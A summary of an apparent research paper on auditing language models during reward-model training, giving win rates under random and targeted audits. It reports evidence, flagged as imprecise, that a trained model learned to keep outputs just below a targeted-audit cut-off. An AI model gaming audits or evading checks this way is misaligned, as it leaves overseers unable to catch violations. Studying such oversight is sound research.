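*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment with audits during model training. The training rewarded outputs that scored well with an imperfect automatic grader (a reward model) and penalised violations found by audits. A separate judge then compared the trained models' outputs with alternatives. The trained models won 66.6% of comparisons without audits, and 67.2% when 2% of outputs were audited and the penalty was severe. The win rate rose by about 3.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the audit rate. Rare audits with a severe penalty achieved little here, whereas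 in the two-type example a higher penalty can make up for fewer audits.

Targeted audits, which checked outputs on which two automatic graders disagreed by more than a set amount, were no more efficient per audit than random ones. Slightly more outputs than expected fell just below the cut-off for a targeted audit, an excess of 3.7% compared with 0.1% under random audits. This suggests that the model learned to avoid the cut-off, but the estimate is imprecise (range 0.1% to 7.5%). Any avoidance was limited, since the share of outputs that qualified for a targeted audit rose from the planned 5% to 8.2%.
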